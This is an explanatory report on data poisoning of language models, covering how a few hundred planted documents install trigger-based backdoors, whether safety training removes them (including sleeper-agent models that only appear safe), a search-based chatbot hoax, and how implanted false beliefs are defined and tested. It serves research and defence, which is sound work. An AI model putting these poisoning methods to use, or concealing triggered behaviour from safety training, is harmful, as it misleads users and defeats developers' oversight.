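# Implanting false beliefs in language models with few documents, and how this differs from a backdoor

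## How training documents change what a language model says

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets nearly all its knowledge of the world from documents, most of them from the public web, where anyone can publish. A person can therefore write documents solely to change a future model. Researchers have studied two such changes. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase. A false belief is an untrue claim that the model treats as true without needing a special phrase to trigger it. Both start from planted documents, but they may need different numbers of them. Comparing the two requires a basic understanding of how training works, a way to count the documents, and a distinction between what a model learned in training and what a chatbot has just looked up.

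### From documents to weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights (or parameters) are the numbers, often billions of them, that turn the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts these numbers. The training program takes a passage, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, and adds up a penalty:

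L = − Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the penalty, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty and goes on to the next batch of passages. It does not check whether a passage is true. Training on the false sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" makes "Rome" a little more probable after "The Eiffel Tower is in", just as training on the correct sentence does for "Paris".

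Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model starts with random weights and is trained on a very large general corpus. A common rule of thumb, "Chinchilla-optimal" training, is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed this rule to pretrain models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which comes to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest.

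Continued pretraining means training a partly or fully trained model on further documents, using the original pretraining procedure. This takes much less computation than starting over. For some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original training, using a mixture of clean and planted text.

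Finetuning comes after pretraining and is shorter, with a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. The data are usually example requests with good responses, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. A developer can also finetune on ordinary articles and reports, in which case finetuning differs from continued pretraining mostly in scale.

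Full finetuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W₀, which has n_out rows and n_in columns, with W₀ + BA. B has n_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and n_in columns, and the rank r is small. This reduces the number of trainable values from n_in × n_out to r × (n_in + n_out). *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8 as typical, which means training 65,536 values instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it can cut the number of trainable parameters in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000, and that it matched or beat full finetuning in quality on the four models compared. This report treats LoRA like any other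 training because the addition stays in effect after the training documents are gone.

### Data poisoning and how to count it

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change the resulting model. The usual worry is that an outsider will do this. Souly and colleagues consider attackers who edit the public web before a developer collects it, and attackers among the contractors who write finetuning data, a route they describe as less well studied. Researchers use the same technique when they plant documents in their own model's training data, and most knowledge about poisoning comes from such experiments.

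The amount of poisoned training data needed can be measured in several ways, and published figures are easy to misread if the reader confuses one measure with another.

- The number of documents is a plain count of the planted texts.
- Their share is the fraction of the training data that they make up, usually in tokens.
- The number of exposures is how often training passes over a planted document: documents times epochs, where an epoch is one full pass through the data.

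The table places 250 planted documents of 500 tokens each (125,000 tokens in total) in three corpora: a finetuning set of 10,000 documents of the same length and the two pretraining corpora described above. The last column gives the number of 500-token documents that would make up 0.1% of each corpus.

| Corpus | Total tokens | Share of the 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
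| Finetuning set | 5 million | 2.5% | 10 |
| Pretraining, 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| Pretraining, 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 0.00005% | 520,000 |

The count is the same in every row, while the share falls by a factor of 52,000 from top to bottom. An attacker who needs a fixed count writes the same number of documents whatever the size of the model, but one who needs a fixed share has to write half a million for the largest corpus here, and more for anything bigger. The share also depends on document length. Souly and colleagues planted documents averaging 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smaller pretraining corpus and 0.00016% of the larger. Those percentages are more than three times those in the table for the same number of documents.

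Earlier work on pretraining poisoning generally assumed that share was the thing to measure, and there is a decent theoretical reason to think so. Suppose that a fraction f of all the passages that begin "The Eiffel Tower is in" go on with "Rome" and the rest with "Paris". If the model gives "Rome" a probability q, its average penalty on that word is

− f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = f. So 250 false passages against 25,000 true ones should, on this reckoning, leave the model saying "Rome" about 1% of the time. This is only a sketch, since a real model carries over what it learns from one wording to another and never fits its data perfectly. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which pulls against the dilution. Still, the sketch brings out something that the table hides: the f in the formula is a share of the passages on that one subject. A planted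 claim about the Eiffel Tower competes with a great many true sentences. A planted claim about something nobody has ever written about competes with none, however large the corpus around it.

The number of exposures can differ even when the other two measures are the same. If a developer trains for four epochs on a set with 250 planted documents, the model gets 1,000 exposures, but the planted documents' share of the training data doesn't change because everything else repeats too. Training for one epoch on 1,000 different planted documents also gives 1,000 exposures, but with far more varied wording. Document counts from a one-epoch experiment and a ten-epoch experiment are therefore not directly comparable.

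The number of times a model is trained on planted documents doesn't fully determine whether an attack succeeds, because training updates the weights once per batch, not once per document. When Souly and colleagues packed many planted samples into each batch, the attack needed more samples to succeed. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted data, but leave this for others to test. They also expect the number of planted samples per batch to matter little in real attacks, where planted documents would rarely land in the same batch.

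### Changing the weights and changing the context

After a developer deploys a model, its weights normally stay the same until the next round of training. The context changes from one conversation to the next, and consists of all the text the model can read when it answers: the developer's instructions, the user's question, earlier messages, and any documents the software has fetched. Many chatbots now have a search tool for fetching web pages. In this process, called retrieval, the software sends a query to a search engine and copies text from the pages it finds into the context, and the model then writes its answer with access to that text.

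Retrieval can change answers a good deal without any training. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the same model gave answers without errors to 93.9% of a set of ChatGPT queries when it could search and to 88.0% when it could not. (Other models did the error-checking, so neither figure is exact.)

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, showed that a single false web page could change chatbots' answers. He spent 20 minutes writing a page titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for his personal website. He invented a 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, ranked himself first, and filled the other places with made-up reporters and real ones who had agreed to be included. According to Futurism, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews in Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating his claim within 24 hours, but Anthropic's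 Claude was not. Some of the answers noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously.

Two articles almost certainly gave the wrong explanation for what happened to Germain's page. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), on the security blog Schneier on Security, relayed the story as a case of what its title describes and commented that creating a website is all it takes. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* also attributed the result to companies scraping the web and feeding what they find into their models without vetting.

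The dates are the simplest evidence. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT on December 11, 2025, and its developer page for the model, *GPT-5.2*, gives a knowledge cutoff (the date when the training data end) of August 31, 2025. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in January* (2026) names Gemini 3 as the new default model for AI Overviews worldwide, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives a cutoff of January 2025 for the Pro version. Some users may have had an older or smaller model, but it is hard to see how any of these models could have been trained on a page from the day before.

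Retrieval easily explains the speed. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* describes how some AI tools search the live web and build a response from what they find. Futurism reports that the trick works on questions whose answers are not in the training data. According to Gizmodo, Gemini's answer followed the wording of Germain's page almost exactly. It also noted that Google's search statistics for the topic showed a flat line, so one page could easily dominate it.

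Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with a rival page that put her in first place, and failed. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said this was mainly because his page had better standing with search engines, since his own BBC article had repeated the claim (while calling it false) and several blog posts had picked it up. If he is right, her failure also suggests that the effect came from search, because search ranking plays no part in the training procedure described above.

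The effect didn't last, either. When Gizmodo repeated the question soon afterwards, Google's overview stated that there were no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT gave a made-up list of other reporters. When pressed for real information, it mentioned Germain's title, called it misinformation and linked to his page. Google or OpenAI may have intervened manually, or their search tools may have begun to fetch the many articles about the hoax. Google later extended its spam policy to cover attempts to influence AI-generated answers, and ForkLog reports that offending sites may drop in the rankings or disappear from results. Because this remedy also acts on search, it would not remove a false claim from a model's weights.

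The hot-dog test is good evidence that search-connected chatbots will repeat a claim from a single web page, and Germain found companies using the same method for health products and financial services. The test provides no evidence about whether a model's weights encode a belief. To test that, Germain would have had to switch off the search tool and ask again in a fresh conversation. The models would most likely have had no information about the championship, because their training data ended before he invented it. A future model may well be trained on his page, but probably also on the news coverage that calls it a hoax. Even a model that picked up the claim in training would be an easy case, since before February 2026 there was nothing on the subject for the claim to contradict.

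A model that has learned a claim in training must be able to produce it without the source document in its context. If people have written about the subject before, the model must also produce the claim despite training documents that contradict it. Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to install a simple backdoor in every size of model they pretrained, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Can so few documents also make a model believe something false?

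## What a backdoor is and how few documents install one

Part of the reason why 250 documents were enough may lie in what a backdoor is. A backdoored model has two ways of behaving, and a short piece of text in the input, the trigger, switches between them. Let x be any ordinary input, x + t the same input with the trigger t added, and B the behaviour that the poisoned documents teach. Write p for the poisoned model's probabilities and p₀ for those of the same model trained without the poison. The model has a backdoor if, for nearly all x,

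p(B | x + t) is high, and p(· | x) ≈ p₀(· | x)

The dot stands for any output. Without the trigger, the poisoned model should be almost indistinguishable from the clean one in everything it writes.

Souly and colleagues check this with three measures:

- Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which B appears.
- Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs on which B does not appear.
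- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong phrase on which B does not appear.

The table gives idealised scores for four models. B is switching from English to German, one of the behaviours that Souly and colleagues trained.

| Model | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Near-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always writes German | 100% | 0% | 0% |
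| Writes German after any strange phrase | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Writes German after the trigger only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last row is a backdoor in the full sense. A model that always answers in German would also have a high attack success rate, but its users would notice at once. Near-trigger accuracy detects a model that switches to German for unusual input in general, which users would sooner or later discover through a typing error.

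In one real case, a chat model that Souly and colleagues finetuned on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 scored 96%, 100% and 93% on the three measures. These measures detect only B, so they can miss other damage. To check for it, the group gave a poisoned version of Pythia eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and its scores stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

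### The pretraining experiments

Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities announced their results on 9 October 2025. They pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. At each size, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the corpus. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and twice the usual amount of clean text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

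Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could test for it at any point in pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can only be measured once the model has learned to refuse them.

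To measure gibberish, the group used perplexity, which comes straight from the training penalty L described earlier. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(L / n)

If a model picks every token at random from k equally likely ones, its perplexity is k. The group had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They judged that an increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text.

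With 100 documents, no model reached that point reliably. With 250, all of them did, and the increases exceeded 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's published charts show some variation between models despite the description "near-constant". With 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model's output broke down last, starting about 75% of the way through training, and the model ended with an increase of roughly 240. The larger models broke down between about 45% and 60% of the way through and mostly ended with increases between 400 and 520. With 500 documents, the four curves rose together and finished between 355 and 460.

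The agreement is clearer when those percentages are converted into documents. A model that breaks down 75% of the way through a run with 250 poisoned documents has seen about 190 of them, and one that breaks down at 45% has seen about 110. In the runs with 500 documents, the rise began after 100 to 125. So the threshold for this behaviour seems to be between 100 and 200 documents, which would also explain why 100 were too few.

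Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out the effect of their extra clean text in the comparison across sizes. The runs with halved and doubled corpora address this by changing the amount of clean text while keeping the model size fixed. In each case, the breakdown came after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. This is good evidence, but it covers only a fourfold range of clean text and only the two smaller model sizes.

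The experiments on Pythia, which taught the switch to German, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates. They also poisoned copies of Pythia taken from about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through its original training. Each copy reached a high attack success rate after about four batches of 1,024 samples, all of them poisoned, which is over 4,000 samples. Packing poisoned samples this densely wastes many of them, as the previous section explained, but the number is still a reason not to assume that 250 is always enough.

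### The same pattern in finetuning

Finetuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data over a much wider range. Souly and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate, which depended instead on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same for both harmful requests and the switch to German when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's finetuning service.

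For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 they fitted an equation to the results, where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for β gives

β = [log log(n/2) − log log(1/ASR)] / log(1/0.9)

In the fitted equation, dataset size appears only as the logarithm of a logarithm. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples therefore adds only about 5 to the number of poisoned examples needed, whatever the target success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit about as well. Theirs also predicts that fewer than 40 poisoned examples are needed for an 80% success rate, while the experiments put the number between 50 and 90. I would therefore trust the equation on how little dataset size matters, but not on how many poisoned examples are needed. Dataset size mattered much less than the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves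 the weights. Lowering the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, report the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples for a different behaviour. They used poisoned examples to train Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to answer a triggered request with the single word "Sure". The finetuning sets contained 1,000 to 10,000 examples. For every combination of model and set size, the share of triggered answers that began with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50.

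After "Sure", the Llama models often complied with harmful requests, although no poisoned example contained a harmful answer. Their compliance rates levelled off between 60% and 80%. GPT-3.5 began producing "Sure" at the same threshold but stopped after that word. When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the finetuning data, the threshold for "Sure" rose to about 150 examples, and the smaller Llama model complied with only about 20% of triggered harmful requests. These results support the finding of Souly and colleagues, but the dataset size varied only tenfold, each Llama result is the median of three runs with 100 test requests, and Tan and colleagues did not test inputs similar to the trigger.

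A harder behaviour took many more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that acts by issuing commands to other software, to add an unrequested command when a trigger was present. They varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately over 161 training runs and counted the backdoor as installed at an attack success rate of 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when poisoned examples made up nearly half of the data. Chance also affected the result near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

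| Source | Stage and behaviour | Poisoned examples needed | Range of other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues | Finetuning GPT-3.5, switch to German | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total |
| Tan and colleagues | Finetuning Llama, answering "Sure" | About 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 examples in total |
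| Pallakonda and colleagues | Finetuning an agent, unrequested command | 750 to 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 benign examples |

Within each row, the number of documents needed is roughly constant, which is what "near-constant" means here: the number does not grow much with the amount of clean data. Between rows it differs by a factor of up to 20, with the behaviour, the model and the training settings all changing at once, so 250 documents will not necessarily be enough for every behaviour.

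The share of poisoned data still affects clean accuracy, which is how reliably a backdoored model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when benign examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. The others had learned the behaviour without properly tying it to the trigger. This problem rarely arises in pretraining, because clean text outnumbers poisoned text many thousands of times over.

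### Simple behaviours and harder ones

Anthropic limits its claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". It leaves open whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training. Earlier work found these behaviours harder to install than gibberish. Producing gibberish is about as simple as a behaviour can be, because the model does not need to understand the request and any nonsense will do. Switching to German requires more of the model, since the text still has to make sense.

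The best evidence on a harder behaviour in pretraining comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command. With poison at 0.1% of the corpus, the largest model had a success rate of 92.7% for one type of trigger and 10.5% for another. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. These results are for documents that described the behaviour, which mostly worked better than documents that demonstrated it. The smaller models did worse with both triggers.

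Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the less effective trigger. In the run they used for comparison, the success rate was 20.0% at a poison share of 0.1%. It fell to 0.8% at a share of 0.01% and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, which still meant 2,500 documents. They attribute the slight rise to noise, since each figure comes from a single run.

Ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment thus produced a backdoor that almost never worked. Some of the shortfall may have arisen because Hu and colleagues tested their models after three further stages of training, while Souly and colleagues tested theirs straight after pretraining. The corpus also stayed the same size, so the number and the share of poisoned documents fell together, and the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. It does show that we cannot assume 250 documents are enough for a harder behaviour without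 testing it.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Deployed chat models go through further training after pretraining, which might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues therefore continued to train their German-switching Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, in one run roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Near-trigger accuracy, which dense poisoning had lowered, recovered quickly, so a little clean training made the backdoor more precise before weakening it much. The models all started with attack success rates close to 100%, but they lost their backdoors at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about why, because they had only three mixtures to compare.

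When all the poisoned examples came first in finetuning, training on a further 100,000 clean examples reduced Llama's attack success rate to nearly zero.

Training against the behaviour weakened the backdoor far faster. Souly and colleagues finetuned two poisoned GPT-3.5 models on German questions with English answers, which contradict the habit of answering in German but do not contain the trigger. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. This was a favourable stand-in for safety training, because the trainers knew which behaviour they were looking for.

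The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues finetuned Claude models to misbehave when a trigger was present, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard methods: finetuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which finds inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises it). The backdoors persisted, and according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so that they only looked safe. Souly and colleagues note that in *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors persisted more strongly in larger models, and finetuning on good answers was the most effective of the remedies.

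Later attempts to repeat this gave mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a replication in which researchers trained five Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion, to repeat a hostile sentence whenever the trigger appeared. They then tried to remove the backdoor from each model with two kinds of finetuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and one on answers in the style of a pirate. Finetuning on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Finetuning on pirate answers removed it from all three 70-billion-parameter models and mostly removed it from one of the smaller models. Neither method worked on the other small model.

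Training a model to talk like a pirate sometimes seemed to remove the backdoor. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a repaired model to stop talking that way, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. The outcome also depended on the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) and on how the researchers had produced the training answers, in one respect in the opposite direction to the original paper. The researchers conclude that robust backdoors may be harder to install than the original paper suggested, though they do not say it was wrong.

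These backdoors were also trained on far more than 250 documents. In the replication, at least 50,000 training samples per model, half of the total, contained the trigger, and more training on the backdoor generally made it more robust. Installing a backdoor may therefore take far fewer documents than making it last. The results of Hu and colleagues fit this. When 0.1% of the documents were poisoned, or about half a million, their more effective backdoor had a success rate of 92.0% after finetuning on clean examples and 92.7% after two more stages of clean training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, almost none of the backdoor's effect remained after the last stage.

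### Why the count may matter more than the share

The likeliest explanation is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts what the poisoned documents teach. This is an explanation and not an experimental result. It follows from the sketch in the previous section, in which a trained model's probability for a continuation settles at that continuation's share among passages with the same beginning. Suppose that N poisoned documents follow the trigger with B and that k clean documents contain the trigger but follow it with normal text. Then the model's probability of B after the trigger should settle at

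q = N / (N + k)

The formula leaves out clean documents that don't contain the trigger. If no clean document contains the trigger, k is zero and q is 1 in a corpus of any size. If some clean documents did contain it, they would lower q, as the true sentences about the Eiffel Tower did.

The formula is incomplete, because when k is zero it predicts that one poisoned document would be enough, but 100 were not. It describes the result of unlimited training. A real model gets a limited number of small updates from the poisoned documents, which would explain a threshold. Clean documents also adjust the same weights and can weaken the association, as the slow decay under clean training shows.

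The results of Pallakonda and colleagues support the explanation most directly. Their benign examples contained the same kinds of request as the poisoned ones but no trigger, and quadrupling them did not raise the number of poisoned examples needed. If anything, the benign examples helped the backdoor by teaching the model when to behave normally. The finetuning experiments of Souly and colleagues and of Tan and colleagues are less informative here because the data they increased a hundredfold or tenfold were unrelated requests, which were unlikely to interfere with the backdoor. Both groups added only one untriggered harmful request with a refusal for every poisoned example.

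The speed of removal is also consistent with this. About 100 examples that contradicted the behaviour severely weakened a backdoor in GPT-3.5, while one in Llama took up to 100,000 clean examples to fade. The models and behaviours differ, so this comparison is only rough.

If the explanation is right, share should matter when the poison does compete with clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied poison that has no trigger and simply makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Their theory starts from a training objective in which the poisoned share ε appears explicitly,

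(1 − ε) × (penalty on clean text) + ε × (penalty on poisoned text)

and in their pretraining runs the damage grew approximately as a power of ε.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) comes closer to studying implanted beliefs. It tested whether planted comments in online discussions could make a model favour one of two named entities, again without a trigger. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points when the poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, by 9.5 at 0.01% and by 18.6 at 0.1%. There was no sharp threshold like the one for gibberish. After finetuning, the shift at 0.1% fell to 7.4 points, and larger models kept a smaller proportion of their shifts.

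Neither work varied count and share independently, so both are only suggestive. None of the experiments above ran a direct test, which would add the trigger to more and more clean documents, follow it with normal text each time, and check whether the number of poisoned documents needed rises in proportion.

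## What it means for a model to believe a false claim

Researchers can easily test whether they have implanted a backdoor because they chose both the trigger and the behaviour. A false belief has no trigger, and no single output proves that a model holds it. A model that believes honey spoils quickly might show this in a recipe or in advice about food storage, but a model that doesn't believe it might still repeat the claim when asked. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as believing a claim before they can measure how many documents it takes to implant the belief.

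### Belief as consistent behaviour

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, treat a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaves in line with it, and later add that it should do so "in a wide range of contexts". They say it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense, but they needed a definition to evaluate synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is further training on machine-written documents that present a chosen claim as true.

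Their definition is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, which is justified if it predicts the system's behaviour well. Someone playing against a chess program does better by assuming it wants to protect its queen than by studying its circuits. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the program really wants anything. Belief is also a matter of degree, because the predictions can work in some situations and fail in others.

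In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) suggest that a language model might keep track of which statements are true because this helps it predict text. They consider this hypothesis plausible, though it may be wrong. Some critics object that a model can't believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. They compare models to humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants and who keep track of the truth about many things as a by-product.

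Pretence is a bigger problem for a behavioural definition. An actor playing someone who thinks the Earth is flat behaves on stage just as a real believer would. Dennett's approach can separate the two, but only in a situation where the actor and the believer would act differently. Bayes' rule shows how much a test can contribute:

odds of belief over pretence, after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | believes) / P(pass | pretends)

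If a model that only pretends to believe the claim nearly always passes the test, the last fraction is at most slightly above 1, so passing is almost no evidence that a model believes the claim rather than pretends to. The test may still be good at detecting a model that never learned the claim.

### Belief depth

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge the model acquired in pretraining. The paper uses three criteria: generality, robustness and internal representation.

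Generality means the model uses the claim in tasks that don't ask about it. One implanted claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model then had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

Some generality is surely necessary for belief, since without it the model has only learned a sentence. It is harder to say how much. For a perfectly rational agent, probability theory gives an answer. If C is the claim and D is something that C makes likely, then

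P(D) ≥ P(C) × P(D | C)

To be consistent, an agent that is 90% sure of the baking temperature, and 80% sure that ovens wear out early if that temperature is right, must be at least 72% sure that ovens wear out early. People often break this rule, and we still say they have beliefs.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) uses this kind of rational agent as the standard for judging changes to a model's knowledge. Its benchmarks would test whether the changed beliefs are appropriately confident, generalise and fit together logically. It also questions whether the standard applies, because a language model may be more like a database or a simulator of agents than a rational agent. It is not irrational for a database to leave related entries unchanged when one entry changes. A simulator could produce the answers of a character who believes the claim, which raises the problem of pretence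 again.

Even a rational agent may not know what should follow from a false claim. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the year might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. To deal with this, Slocum and colleagues first write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, including the claim's background and some of its consequences. They then base the training documents on that description.

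Implanting a false claim can also change too many of a model's other beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* reports that SDF changed related beliefs in a model with 3 billion parameters, but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion parameters kept its control beliefs more reliably, but its related beliefs did not always change much.

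A model can pass tests of generality without believing a claim, because a capable model can work out what would follow if the claim were true. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), models used it in related tasks too. They do not count this as belief, because the prompted models often abandoned the claim under pressure.

The robustness criterion covers such pressure. In one test, Slocum and colleagues tell the model that it was finetuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believes. In another, a second model argues against the claim over four turns of conversation.

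An implanted belief should be robust, but it need not survive every challenge. People can be argued out of real beliefs, and a rational agent should give up a false belief when it sees good evidence. A fairer test is whether the implanted claim holds up about as well as a true claim that the model knew to a similar extent. A model that only pretends to believe the claim should do badly on this test, because it has no reason to keep asserting the claim once someone asks what it really thinks, unless it treats denying the pretence as part of the role.

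Researchers assess the third criterion, internal representation, by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model represents a statement as true. Many accounts of belief do not require any particular internal representation, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, and people successfully attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone could look inside a brain.

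Their case for looking inside language models is practical. An experimenter can get a person to reveal a degree of belief by paying for accuracy. The person announces a probability x and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone whose real degree of belief is p can then expect

p × [1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − x²]

which is highest when x = p, so honesty pays best. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and alter all of its activations, which they can't do with a person.

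Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic, for example by not marking a statement and its negation as both true.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when deciding what to write.

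One implanted falsehood doesn't violate the accuracy standard, which concerns the model's knowledge as a whole. The use standard matters more here, because a probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought language models offered too little behaviour to judge their beliefs by. That argument has weakened since 2024, because models now carry out tasks with software tools. Slocum and colleagues include such tasks in their tests of generality.

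A model that is only pretending to believe a claim can also pass the usual version of this test. An ordinary truth probe classified most false claims as true when they were simply put in the system prompt. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes that could tell most implanted claims from true statements, but they warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". The probes may have detected some other trace of the artificial documents, so failing the stricter test does not prove that a model disbelieves the claim.

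### The tests and their flaws

Most of the evidence about implanted claims comes from five behavioural tests. Wang and colleagues introduced the first four in the table, and Slocum and colleagues added the fifth.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as belief | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | A question on the subject | An answer closer to the implanted claim than to the true one | Many answers may be vague, or refusals |
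| Multiple choice, true answer possibly missing | Four options, one of which fits the implanted claim | Choosing that option | The wording can give the answer away |
| Multiple choice, true answer present | Options that include both the true and the implanted claim | Choosing the implanted claim | The false option may look likelier from the start |
| Choosing between two accounts | Full descriptions of both versions | Judging the implanted version more likely | The model can tell that one version is false |
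| Finding the error | A text that assumes the implanted claim | Failing to identify the claim as false | The model may simply overlook it |

In the first four tests, Wang and colleagues vary whether the question suggests that something may be fake and whether the model can reason before it answers. They expect a model in real use to face both conditions. They consider choosing between two accounts the strictest test.

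The scores mean little without a comparison to the same model before training. On multiple-choice questions where the true answer could be missing from the options, the original models scored above the 25% expected from guessing, because the wording sometimes gave the answer away. The original model also often preferred the false version of events that happened after its training data ended. Wang and colleagues had chosen newsworthy events for this category, and surprising news tends to look less likely than an uneventful made-up story.

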